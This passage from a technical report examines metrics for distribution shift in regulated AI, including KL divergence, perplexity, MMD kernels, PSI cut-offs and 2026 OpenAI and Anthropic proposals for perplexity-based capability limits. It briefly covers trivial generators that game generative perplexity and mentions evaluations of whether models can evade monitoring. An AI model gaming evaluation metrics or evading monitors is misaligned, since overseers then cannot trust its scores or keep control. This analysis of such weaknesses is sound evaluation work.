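*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) showed the same effect in models compressed to make them cheaper to run. It tested six ways of storing the parameters at lower precision in Llama 2 and Yi, which are now old models. Accuracy on seven standard tests stayed within about 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On one set of grade-school mathematics problems, 12–30% flipped under two of the methods. Roughly as many answers flipped in each direction, because the models were less confident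 in their wrong answers and so changed them more readily.

Perplexity can hide such changes in the same way. Dutta and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of individual tokens before and after compression, and the differences looked like symmetric noise, which cancels in the average. The KL divergence between the two models can't fall below zero at any token, so it doesn't cancel. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, ranking the compressed models by KL divergence gave almost the same order as ranking them by the share of flipped answers (rank correlation 0.98).

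Perplexity and accuracy are capability metrics, while KL divergence and the share of flipped answers are distance metrics. A rule about change needs a distance metric. For the health authority, the share of flipped answers would be easier to explain than KL divergence, but a rank correlation between the two shows only that they rank models similarly, not how many flips to expect at 0.1 nats.

### Per token, per answer and in which direction

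A threshold in nats is incomplete without the unit of text it applies to. In the chatbot example, the divergence is 0.154 nats per question. If a question averages 20 tokens and the wording of each kind of question stays the same, this is only 0.0077 nats per token, enough to raise a perplexity of 8 to 8.06. The tripling of dose questions would therefore exceed a threshold of 0.1 nats per question but fall far below one of 0.1 nats per token. Over an answer of 300 tokens, 0.1 nats per token adds up to 30 nats, which means that the new model assigns the old model's answers, by geometric mean, about a ten-trillionth of the probability that the old model assigned them.

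Tokens are not a standard unit, because each developer chooses a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same total probability to a 1,000-byte passage, for a loss of 500 nats. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses are 2.0 and 2.5 nats per token, and their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Both have the same loss per byte, 0.5 nats or 0.72 bits. A rule that covers several developers should therefore set its threshold per byte or per whole answer.

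Averaging over tokens can also hide a large change at one important token. For example, a single token in a 300-token answer might give the dose of a drug. The old model picks the right dose with probability 0.99 and a wrong one with probability 0.01, while the new model picks each half the time, so half of the patients who ask now get the wrong dose. If everything else stays the same, the divergence from old to new at that token is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5), or 0.64 nats. Averaged over the answer, it is 0.002 nats per token, and perplexity rises by 0.2%.

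With the new model first, the divergence at the same token is 1.61 nats, two and a half times as large. The old-first direction averages over what the old model would have written, so it rises steeply when the new model stops giving answers that the old one gave. The new-first direction averages over what the new model writes and rises when it produces text that the old one hardly ever did, so it is the more natural choice for a regulator worried about rare harmful outputs.

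### Confident errors and fluent nonsense

Low perplexity does not guarantee correct answers, even when the text and the tokeniser stay fixed. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove this for a broad class of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They consider models that copy strings of 0s and 1s. If a model copies one kind of string with near-certainty at every length, there must also be long strings that it fails to copy even though its loss on them approaches zero. They also tested a small transformer and Google's Gemma 3 4B on strings of 0s and on the same strings with a 1 at the end. The losses on the two kinds of string drew closer as the strings grew longer.

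The arithmetic is the same as for the dose. Suppose a model copying 1,000 digits gives probability 0.9999 to each of the first 999 correct digits and 0.001 to the last. Its total loss is about 7 nats, or 0.007 nats per digit. Its perplexity is therefore only 1.007, even though it will almost certainly get the last digit wrong.

They also show that perplexity can rank the less accurate of two models as better, because it depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Take a yes-or-no task on which a model gives its chosen answer the same probability every time. A model that is right 80% of the time and gives its answers 80% probability has a loss of 0.50 nats. A second model that is right 85% of the time but gives its answers 99% probability has a loss of 0.70 nats, and so a higher perplexity. In their experiments on a model in training, distribution shift was a main cause of such wrong rankings.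 This is a problem for a rule about shift, because perplexity is least dependable in the conditions the rule is meant to detect.

Perplexity is even easier to mislead when the AI system writes the text itself. Researchers who work on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it from left to right, usually cannot calculate the probability that their model gives to a text. They have it write samples and let another model score them, and they call the result generative perplexity. With G for the generator and Q for the scorer, the loss is now

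$$\mathrm{E}_G[-\ln Q(x)] = H(G) + D(G \,\|\, Q)$$

The entropy is now that of the generator, so the generator can lower its score by producing less varied text. It gets the best possible score by always repeating the scorer's single most probable text.

Franca and Tong built four generators that involve no training. One cycles through the 400 most common tokens in OpenWebText, starting with a comma, "the" and a full stop. Its generative perplexity, where lower is better, is 19.6, against 20.7 for a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters and 17.1 for human text. On news sentences, a version with 64 tokens scored 29.4, far better than the 56.9 for real sentences. Measuring the variety of tokens within each sample, a common safeguard, did not expose the 400-token generator, because its list is more varied than ordinary prose. The generator clearly failed on measures that compare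 the samples with real text.

A threshold on the perplexity of a chatbot's answers would have the same weakness. The cycling generator is within 0.14 nats per token of human text, so it would pass a rule that allowed a difference of up to 0.2 nats in either direction. A developer is unlikely to submit gibberish, but a chatbot that gave everyone the same bland advice to see a doctor could score very well.

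### A limit on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity to limit how capable AI models may become. The proposal does not address distribution shift, but it tests whether a rule can be based on perplexity at all. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued on 22 November that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards, and published the company's own figures.

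According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity (average loss) of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI measured all the models on code excluded from their training data, so the entropy of the text is constant and each fall in loss is an equal fall in KL divergence. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, so the remaining divergence is also unknown.

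If the figures are in nats per token, the step from 0.91 to 0.76 cut perplexity by only 14%. Its significance became clear from what the models could do and could not be read off the scale beforehand. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which value. The number is also falling faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a decline of 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and 0.156 a year since. A fall of 0.1 takes four and a half years at the first rate and under eight months at the second.

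On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a proposal for shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers could pass successive capability thresholds only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards. The essay recommends basing the thresholds on perplexity "alongside other evaluations", and the safeguards for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

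Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. OpenAI's figures describe models after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and write working code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report from a Chinese technology site, lists the figures that Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability:

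| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. Kaplan also warns that a cap on loss could push developers towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Instead, Kaplan would combine a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies.

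The scores are Anthropic's own, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's curve shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. This is a strong case against a limit on perplexity alone, though OpenAI did not propose one. The health authority would likewise have to measure the chatbot that patients use, not only the base model's loss, because the developer could retrain the chatbot with reinforcement learning without changing that loss.

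Losses are also hard to compare across developers. Faisal reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves can be compared only in shape, since each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Even OpenAI's curve may not be consistent, because the company changed its tokeniser with GPT-4o and, as Mowshowitz notes, may not have corrected for this. A regulator could measure every model's loss per byte on the same text. It would have to keep the text secret, since a developer who had it could train on it and lower the loss without improving the model. However, outsiders could not then check the regulator's figures.

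## Why does a kernel distance have no fixed scale?

The value of MMD depends on the kernel as well as the data, so the same shift can give a large number or a small one. When a normal distribution moves by one standard deviation, the KL divergence is 0.5 nats, but the MMD can be 0.18, 0.42 or 0.10, depending on the kernel's bandwidth. MMD has no general conversion like the one from nats to perplexity. With a fixed kernel, MMD can bound the harm a shift does, but only under conditions that are hard to check. Some kernels do give values that can be interpreted, and MMD is easier to estimate from samples than KL divergence.

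### One shift, three values

The usual kernel for continuous data is the Gaussian kernel, where γ is the bandwidth:

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-y)^2}{2\gamma^2}\right)$$

Two identical points have a similarity of 1. Points one bandwidth apart have a similarity of 0.61, and points three bandwidths apart have 0.01.

Suppose the health authority also monitors a diagnostic tool that reads patients' blood glucose. At approval the readings follow a normal distribution, and a year later the whole distribution has moved up by one standard deviation. The spread is unchanged, so two patients from the same period are equally similar on average in both periods, and the squared MMD is twice the gap between that average and the average for two patients from different periods. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*,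 derive a general formula for normal distributions. For a single measurement that moves by m standard deviations, with the bandwidth also in standard deviations, it becomes

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{2\gamma}{\sqrt{\gamma^2+2}}\left(1 - e^{-m^2/(2\gamma^2+4)}\right)$$

Setting m to 1 gives these values:

| Bandwidth | Average similarity, same period | Average similarity, different periods | Squared MMD | MMD |
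|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.577 | 0.489 | 0.177 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.0097 | 0.10 |

At a bandwidth of 0.1, hardly any two patients count as similar, even within one period, while at 10 nearly all of them do. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017) point out in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* that a kernel loses all information about the data at either extreme. For this shift, 0.42 is about the highest kernel distance that any bandwidth can give.

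A low MMD can therefore result from a poorly chosen bandwidth. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) compares bandwidths from 0.1 to 10 in one test, which was noticeably worse at detecting real differences at both ends of that range. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulates month-long monitoring. In those simulations, MMD with default kernel settings detected almost none of the drift, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares one variable at a time, detected it on up to 90% of the days when it was present.

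An MMD is not a percentage either, and its upper limit depends on the kernel. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, lists the range of MMD as zero to infinity. That is right for kernels in general, but with a Gaussian kernel MMD cannot exceed √2, or about 1.41.

### Letting the data choose the bandwidth

The most common way to choose a bandwidth is the median heuristic, which uses the median distance between all pairs of points in the pooled samples. Garreau and colleagues note that some people divide this median by √2. In the glucose example, doing so lowers the bandwidth from 1.07 to 0.76 but changes the MMD only from 0.42 to 0.41.

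The heuristic does move the scale when the number of measurements changes. Suppose the tool reads 10 or 100 independent measurements for each patient, all with the same spread, and only glucose moves. The other measurements push every pair of patients further apart, so the median rises:

| Measurements per patient | Median distance, used as bandwidth | KL divergence (nats) | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
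| 1 | 1.07 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 14 | 0.5 | 0.055 |

A threshold of 0.1 would detect the change in glucose when it is one of 10 measurements, but not when it is one of 100. A developer could also lower the score by adding measurements that never change. Reddi and colleagues show that in this kind of example the squared MMD falls at best in inverse proportion to the number of measurements, and that the median heuristic achieves this rate. A bandwidth fixed at 1 would do far worse, giving an MMD of less than a trillionth with 100 measurements.

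Reddi and colleagues also think that earlier experiments made MMD look better with many measurements than it is. In one well-known simulation, Gretton and colleagues shifted the average of every measurement, so the KL divergence grew with each measurement they added. When Reddi and colleagues held the KL divergence constant as they added measurements, the test became steadily less able to detect the shift.

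The scale can also change from month to month. The monitor in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) sets its bandwidth from a pool of reference and recent data, so each new batch can change the kernel. The bandwidth tends to be larger when the two samples are further apart. A regulator could avoid this by calculating the bandwidth once from the reference data and keeping it fixed. Values from different months would then be comparable, but values from two tools with different reference data still would not be.

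### Different events with the same value

Even with a fixed kernel, very different events can produce the same MMD. Suppose the authority compares a single measurement, glucose, using a bandwidth of 1, and finds an MMD of 0.05. Every patient's measured glucose may have risen by 0.11 standard deviations, perhaps because a laboratory recalibrated its machine.

Alternatively, most patients may be unchanged, while a small share now come from a group with wholly different readings. The MMD then equals that share multiplied by the MMD between the newcomers and earlier patients. If the newcomers' readings are as spread out as the earlier patients' but far from them, the MMD between the two groups is √(2 × 0.577), or 1.07, so an overall MMD of 0.05 corresponds to a share of 0.05/1.07, or 4.7%. The share is smaller if each group clusters more tightly, falling to 3.5% in the limiting case where the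 MMD between the groups reaches √2.

KL divergence separates these events clearly. With the later distribution as the first argument, it is 0.0065 nats for the small general rise and about 2.1 nats for the arrival of the new group, if that group's readings are centred ten standard deviations away. The authority would probably ignore the first change, but the second could mean that the tool is now being used on patients of a kind it was never tested on.

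For some kernels, a change in average and a change in spread can also have similar squared MMDs, as *Directional Kernel Mean Difference* (2026) notes. At a bandwidth of 1, for example, glucose readings that keep their average but become 2.7 times as spread out give an MMD of 0.42, the same as a rise of one standard deviation in the average. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance* (2025) found pairs of distributions with equal MMDs, some of which were easier to tell apart than others using samples of 50. It proposes a rescaled MMD that removes part of this difference, but the rescaling uses the same kernel, so the rescaled value still depends on the bandwidth.

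Some papers report the squared MMD, which makes comparison harder. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses the name MMD for the squared distance, and *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026) grades the severity of drift in an industrial process by applying cut-offs to the squared distance. At a bandwidth of 10, a glucose rise of one standard deviation gives an MMD of 0.098 and a squared MMD of 0.0097, so a threshold of 0.05 would require a review if it applied to the MMD but not if it applied to the squared MMD. Doubling a small shift roughly doubles the MMD and roughly quadruples the squared MMD.

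### What an MMD can say about harm

MMD does have a general meaning, which comes from its definition as the largest gap in averages over a class of functions set by the kernel. Each function in the class has a size, called its norm, and MMD considers functions of size 1 or less. A function that rises and falls steeply has a larger norm than a gentle one of the same height. For any function f in the class,

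$$\left|\mathrm{E}_P[f] - \mathrm{E}_Q[f]\right| \le \lVert f\rVert \times \mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)$$

If f(x) is the tool's error rate for patients with glucose reading x, the left side is the change in its overall error rate. A regulator who knew the norm of f could calculate the largest possible increase in that overall rate for a given MMD.

Suppose the error rate peaks at 10% for patients one standard deviation above the original average and falls on both sides in a Gaussian curve with a width of one standard deviation. At a bandwidth of 1, this curve has a norm of 0.1, so an MMD of 0.42 limits the change in the overall error rate to 4.2 percentage points. The true change is 1.6 points. At a bandwidth of 0.1, the MMD is less than half as large, at 0.18, but the same curve has a norm of 0.27, so the limit is nearly unchanged at 4.7 points.

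At a bandwidth of 10 there is no limit, because every function in the class varies far more gently than this error curve. An error rate that jumps at a cut-off, for example because the tool applies a fixed diagnostic threshold, is outside the class at every bandwidth.

In *TRACE*, Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026) use this inequality in a tool for deciding whether to replace one model with another. They assume that the right answer to a given input stays the same and that the expected loss belongs to the kernel's class. If the first assumption is false, the bound can fail completely, as it does when the guidance on doses changes but the questions people ask the chatbot do not.

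The norm of a real model's loss is unknown, so Anjidani and colleagues estimate it. They use labelled examples to fit a smooth curve that predicts the loss from the input, then calculate the norm of that curve. They describe the result as a way to set the scale of the MMD term, not as a certified upper bound. An authority with enough labelled examples could instead measure the error rate directly.

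One of their experiments shows why a falling MMD can mislead. They adapted an image model from photographs to paintings, choosing which paintings to label to reduce the MMD. As the number of labelled paintings rose from 50 to 250, the MMD fell from 0.177 to 0.098, but the change in the model's loss on the original photographs grew from 3.35 to 4.48. Retraining with 250 labelled paintings had changed the model's outputs much more, which the distance between inputs does not measure. They advise anyone who uses the MMD version to report the kernel and bandwidth.

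### Why use a kernel at all?

KL divergence has a fixed unit, but in many settings nobody can estimate it reliably. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) proves that without limits on the two distributions, the worst-case error is infinite at any sample size, even with only two categories. Rare events cause the difficulty. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's questions are now about a new drug, but the 200 questions sampled at approval included none about it. If the true share at approval was one in a million, the divergence is 0.08 nats. If it was one in a billion, the divergence is 0.15 nats. In both cases a sample of 200 would almost certainly contain no questions about the drug, so the authority could not use it to tell which value is correct.

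*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves a related result, that no method that works for every distribution can use samples to guarantee, with high confidence, that a KL divergence is large. Estimates become possible with further assumptions. For example, in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) assume for several such measures that no outcome is vastly more probable under one distribution than under the other.

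MMD avoids this problem because very small probabilities hardly affect it. With a kernel that treats two questions as similar only if they are of the same kind, the new drug gives an MMD of 0.014 whether its original share was a millionth or a billionth. Reddi and colleagues note that the error in estimating squared MMD shrinks at the same rate as the sample grows, however many measurements each data point contains, although squared MMD itself may shrink as measurements are added. For continuous data, even *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026), which argues for monitoring with divergences, calls MMD the method of choice.

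However, MMD may miss a rare but dangerous change. A value of 0.014 would fall below most thresholds, yet the chatbot might give harmful advice about the new drug. Ribero and colleagues likewise consider MMD suitable for smooth variations but warn that it might miss subtle or localised ones.

With a Gaussian kernel, squared MMD is never greater than KL divergence, so an MMD of 0.42 means the KL divergence is at least about 0.18 nats. But a small MMD sets no upper limit on KL divergence, which could still be infinite.

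### Kernels with readable values

An authority can also choose a kernel whose MMD is easy to interpret. The same-kind kernel gave an MMD of 0.283 when the share of dose questions rose from 10% to 30%. The squared value, 0.08, is the sum of the squared changes in the two shares, 0.2² + 0.2². With only two kinds of question, dividing the MMD by √2 gives the change in each share, here 20 percentage points.

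A kernel can instead measure correctness, equalling 1 when two answers both pass an automatic check and 0 otherwise. The MMD is then the difference between the two pass rates, so a fall from 80% to 74% gives 0.06. Gao and colleagues discuss such a kernel but warn that it is coarse. Two versions of a chatbot with the same pass rate have an MMD of zero, even if they answer many questions differently.

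*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a same-or-different kernel to check whether a company that rents out an AI model is serving the one it advertises. The model attempts 20 everyday tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, 50 times each. Each task comes with several equivalent tools, such as calendar programs from different firms, and the test records how often the model picks each tool. The squared MMD is the sum of the squared differences between the served and advertised models' frequencies, where each frequency is a share of all 1,000 attempts.

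Among 36 small open models, the average squared MMD was mostly 0.0005 to 0.0008 between members of the same family and about 0.0015 between members of different families. These numbers look small because the largest possible value with 20 tasks is only 0.1. Multiplying by 20 gives the average for a single task, which is 0.03 for models from different families. If the models differ only in how they divide their choices between two tools, and sampling noise is ignored, 0.03 corresponds to about 12% of choices moving from one tool to the other. The same behaviour would score twice as high with 10 tasks, so even with this kernel, a score can't be interpreted without knowing the number of tasks.

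The kernel also determines which changes the distance detects. Wang and colleagues altered only the standing instructions of five models, each in three ways. Their test classified the model as different in 1 of the 15 cases, while Gao and colleagues' test, which compares the wording of answers, did so in 10. These were false alarms for someone checking a model's identity, but the health authority might want to know about such changes, because new instructions can affect the advice patients receive.

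### A change of units

Readable kernels work best with categories. For continuous measurements, *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (Spini, 2021) gives a strong reason to prefer KL divergence. Spini asks how far a population would have to differ from the one in an experiment before the experiment's conclusion failed, and wants the answer not to depend on how researchers record the data. KL divergence does not change under any reversible transformation, such as changing units or taking logarithms. MMD and other distances defined as the largest difference in averages over a class of functions generally do change. Spini cites a proof that, under standard conditions, requiring this invariance in effect forces such a distance to belong to the same family as KL divergence. Total variation, which belongs to both families, is the familiar exception among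 distances defined like MMD.

British laboratories report blood glucose in millimoles per litre (mmol/L) and American ones in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), with 1 mmol/L equal to about 18 mg/dL. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 mmol/L and the average rises by the same amount. With the bandwidth fixed at 1, the same shift gives an MMD of 0.42 in mmol/L and 0.13 in mg/dL. The KL divergence is 0.5 nats in both. *Signature Maximum Mean Discrepancy Two-Sample Statistical Tests* (2025) reports a similar problem in finance, where expressing returns as percentages changes how well a kernel test performs.

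The median heuristic solves this for simple changes of unit because the bandwidth scales with the data, but only if the formula divides a squared distance by a squared bandwidth. The kernel in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) divides the squared distance by the unsquared median distance, which would give 0.41 for the glucose example in British units and 0.23 in American ones. No version of the heuristic corrects for taking logarithms, which analysts often do with laboratory results, because this changes some distances more than others.

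KL divergence keeps its value under these transformations because it ignores how far apart two readings are, which can be a serious weakness. Suppose an old thermometer rounds to even tenths of a degree and its replacement rounds to odd tenths. The two thermometers never give the same reading, so the KL divergence is infinite, although no patient's temperature has changed. The MMD, by contrast, is about 0.04 at a bandwidth of 1 °C if temperatures have a standard deviation of 1 °C and the new readings are 0.1 °C higher on average. An authority could make the KL divergence finite by grouping the readings into wider bands, but grouping is not reversible, so its value would then depend on the bands chosen.

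## Where do the customary cut-offs come from?

The most familiar cut-offs for distribution shift, 0.1 and 0.25, come from an example in a 1994 book on credit scoring. They apply to the population stability index (PSI), which is the sum of the two KL divergences between binned distributions. The example did not link either value to a particular size of shift, and the cut-offs do not depend on sample size, the number of bins or the consequences of a mistake. Their main advantage is that everyone knows them in advance. Similar bands have since spread to AI assurance.

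### A rule of thumb from banking

Banks use scorecards to turn facts about a customer, such as income, into a probability of default. As du Pisanie, Allison and colleagues explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a bank that predicts defaults over 12 months must wait 12 months to find out whether it was right. In the meantime, it can check whether its current customers still resemble those on whom it built the scorecard. It sorts both groups into bins, for example by score, and compares the share in each bin. If qᵢ is the share in bin i when the bank built the scorecard and pᵢ is the share now, then

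$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} = D(P \,\|\, Q) + D(Q \,\|\, P)$$

The second equality follows from multiplying out the bracket. For the medical-advice chatbot, whose dose questions rose from 10% to 30%, the KL divergences in the two directions were 0.154 and 0.116 nats, so PSI is their sum, 0.27. Banks that act on PSI are therefore using a threshold on the sum of the two KL divergences.

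*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name "population stability index" (PSI) and its cut-offs to a 1994 book by Lewis, although the statistician Jeffreys had introduced the underlying sum in the 1940s. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 requires no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean that the bank has to rebuild its model. Bank supervisors in Europe, the United States and South Africa require the current population to resemble the one used to develop a capital model. However, US guidance on model risk does not prescribe a measure. *The Distribution Drift Bound* (Fields, 2026) describes PSI as the one the industry has converged on.

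If scores follow a normal distribution and the average moves by m standard deviations while the spread stays the same, the KL divergence in each direction is m²/2, so PSI, the sum of the two, is m² before binning. The cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.25 then correspond to moves of about 0.32 and 0.5 standard deviations. This makes them easier to picture, but it doesn't show that a scorecard stops working when the average moves by half a standard deviation.

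Credit scorers also use the same formula to measure how well a fact such as income separates good borrowers from bad ones. They compare those two groups instead of the old and new populations, and call the result information value. Real World Data Science's *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk* (2026) gives its conventional cut-offs as 0.02 for weak, 0.10 for medium and 0.30 for strong. A value of 0.27 would therefore be a medium information value, but a reason to rebuild the model if it measured a change in population. Different decisions can reasonably call for different cut-offs on the same measure, which is a reason for caution about applying these cut-offs to AI.

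### Three cases

Suppose a bank's customers are split evenly between two groups, and the split then changes to 70/30. PSI is 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5) − 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5), or 0.17. The bank should investigate, which seems sensible when a fifth of its customers have in effect moved from one group to the other.

Now suppose a group grows from 1% of customers to 3%. PSI is 0.02 × ln(0.03/0.01) − 0.02 × ln(0.97/0.99), or 0.022, so the population counts as stable although the group's share has tripled. PSI would not exceed 0.1 until the group reached about 6.3%, or 0.25 until it reached about 11%. This may not matter to a bank if the group's loans are small. But if 1% of the chatbot's users are asking about overdoses, the health authority would want to know long before that share reached 6%.

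In the third case, nothing changes. For two samples of n and m cases, sorted into B bins, chance alone gives an average PSI of about

$$(B-1)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

With ten bins and 100 cases in each sample, sampling noise alone produces an average of 9 × 0.02, or 0.18. This is well above the cut-off of 0.1, so a typical comparison would lead to an investigation, and about one in five would exceed 0.25. With 10,000 cases in each sample, the average falls to 0.0018, far below the same cut-off.

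Du Pisanie and colleagues note that PSI shares KL divergence's problem with zeros, because a bin that is empty in only one period makes PSI infinite. Potgieter and colleagues define PSI so that a bin with no current customers adds nothing to the total, which means a group that disappears completely adds less than one that only shrinks.

### What the critics would use instead

Yurdakul and Naranjo showed that a rescaled PSI follows a chi-square distribution in large samples when the underlying distribution has not changed, and argued for cut-offs based on that result. With ten bins and a 5% false-alarm rate, the cut-off would be about 0.34 for two samples of 100 and 0.0034 for two samples of 10,000. This corrects for sampling noise, but a PSI above the cut-off shows only that the shift is statistically significant, not that it is large enough to matter.

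Potgieter and colleagues measured how often the fixed bands would trigger a rebuild. They treated the original shares as known exactly, so only the current sample added noise. With 50 borrowers in ten equal categories, PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of simulations even though nothing had changed. They then simulated a real shift with a symmetric divergence of 0.1, roughly the result when half the categories rise from 10% to 13% and the rest fall to 7%. With 500 borrowers, PSI reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of simulations.

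They count both results against the bands. The first is a clear failure, but the second is a failure only if a bank should rebuild its model at a divergence of 0.1, and under Lewis's bands the bank should at most investigate. The large sample gave a more accurate estimate of a shift that the bands were meant to allow.

Their replacement, the population resemblance statistic, divides the squared change in each category's share by the original share and adds up the results. Its cut-offs depend on the sample size and on a tolerance, δ, which is the largest change in any one category's share that the bank will accept. The tolerance is much easier to discuss than a PSI of 0.25, because a manager can say whether a rise of five percentage points in the riskiest category would matter. It also limits the change in the portfolio's average default rate to δ times the sum of the categories' default rates.

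The recommended way of choosing δ loses much of this advantage. Potgieter and colleagues set it at a multiple of the sampling error, 0.7 in their examples. For 50 borrowers in five equal categories, the tolerance is about 4 percentage points. For 10,000 borrowers in 20 categories, it is 0.15 points. The tolerance then depends mostly on how many borrowers the bank has, although a larger portfolio is not obviously more vulnerable to the same change in its mix.

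Du Pisanie and colleagues discuss three further measures. The first is the largest relative change in any group, which a bank compares with a limit of its own, stricter where it stands to lose more. The second is an average effect size, which divides each change by the standard deviation of group membership and gives larger groups more weight. The third is the overlap, the share of the two distributions that coincides. The cases above come out very differently:

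| Shift | PSI | Largest relative change | Average effect size | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 0.17 | 40% | 0.40 | 80% |
| 1% to 3% | 0.022 | 200% | 0.20 | 98% |
| 10% to 30% (the chatbot) | 0.27 | 200% | 0.67 | 80% |

The small group's growth is as large as the chatbot's shift by relative change, but almost nothing by overlap. Based on their numerical examples, Du Pisanie and colleagues recommend treating an average effect size above 0.1 as important, so all three shifts would count. This is another rule of thumb, and it is stricter than the one for PSI. A 50/50 split that moves to 55/45 reaches an effect size of 0.1, while its PSI is only 0.01.

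The average effect size also depends heavily on how the bank groups its customers. If the other 99% of customers form nine equal groups instead of one, and all nine shrink in proportion, the small group's growth from 1% to 3% scores 0.009 instead of 0.20, while PSI stays at 0.022. So the new measure would miss the tripling in the finely grouped data that banks often use.

### PSI in an audit of language models

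*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) shows how badly the bands can fail on small samples of AI output. The method is to ask a language model the same question many times and measure how much the answers vary. In one part of the study, three models answered five questions about Valentine's Day gifts ten times each. Żatuchin counted the brands in each answer and compared the first five answers to each question with the last five.

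The median PSI across the 15 combinations of model and question was 0.63, two and a half times the level at which a bank might rebuild its model. Yet the whole run took 36 minutes, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no change in any of the 15. A test that reshuffled the early and late answers also found no change (p = 0.26). One version of a regression suggested a decline (p = 0.012), but the result was no longer statistically significant when Żatuchin grouped the data differently (p = 0.17).

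Tests on so few answers could easily miss a real change, so the study doesn't prove that the models were stable. Also, in ten of the 15 combinations, most of the "brands" were fragments of ordinary words. Even so, noise is by far the most likely explanation for the high PSI. With five answers in each half, the formula for chance gives an average PSI of 0.4 with two bins and 0.8 with three, though it is only a rough guide for samples this small.

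Żatuchin, who is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method, now recommends using PSI only with at least 20 answers in each half. Twenty would still be too few for the customary bands, because with five bins, chance alone would give an average PSI of about 0.4. An auditor would need about 800 answers in each half to bring that average down to 0.01.

### Bands for aircraft

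Aviation has begun to acquire bands of its own. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects developers to show that their test data represent the conditions in which an AI system will operate, but gives no figure. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, propose these ranges for the KL divergence from the intended distribution to the test data:

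| KL divergence (nats) | Rating | Suggested consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Excellent | Strong evidence that the data are representative |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Good | Generally acceptable, with reasons |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | Moderate | Collect more data or reduce the risk in other ways |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | Poor | Weakens the argument for approval |
| 0.50 or more | Fail | Puts the claim at risk |

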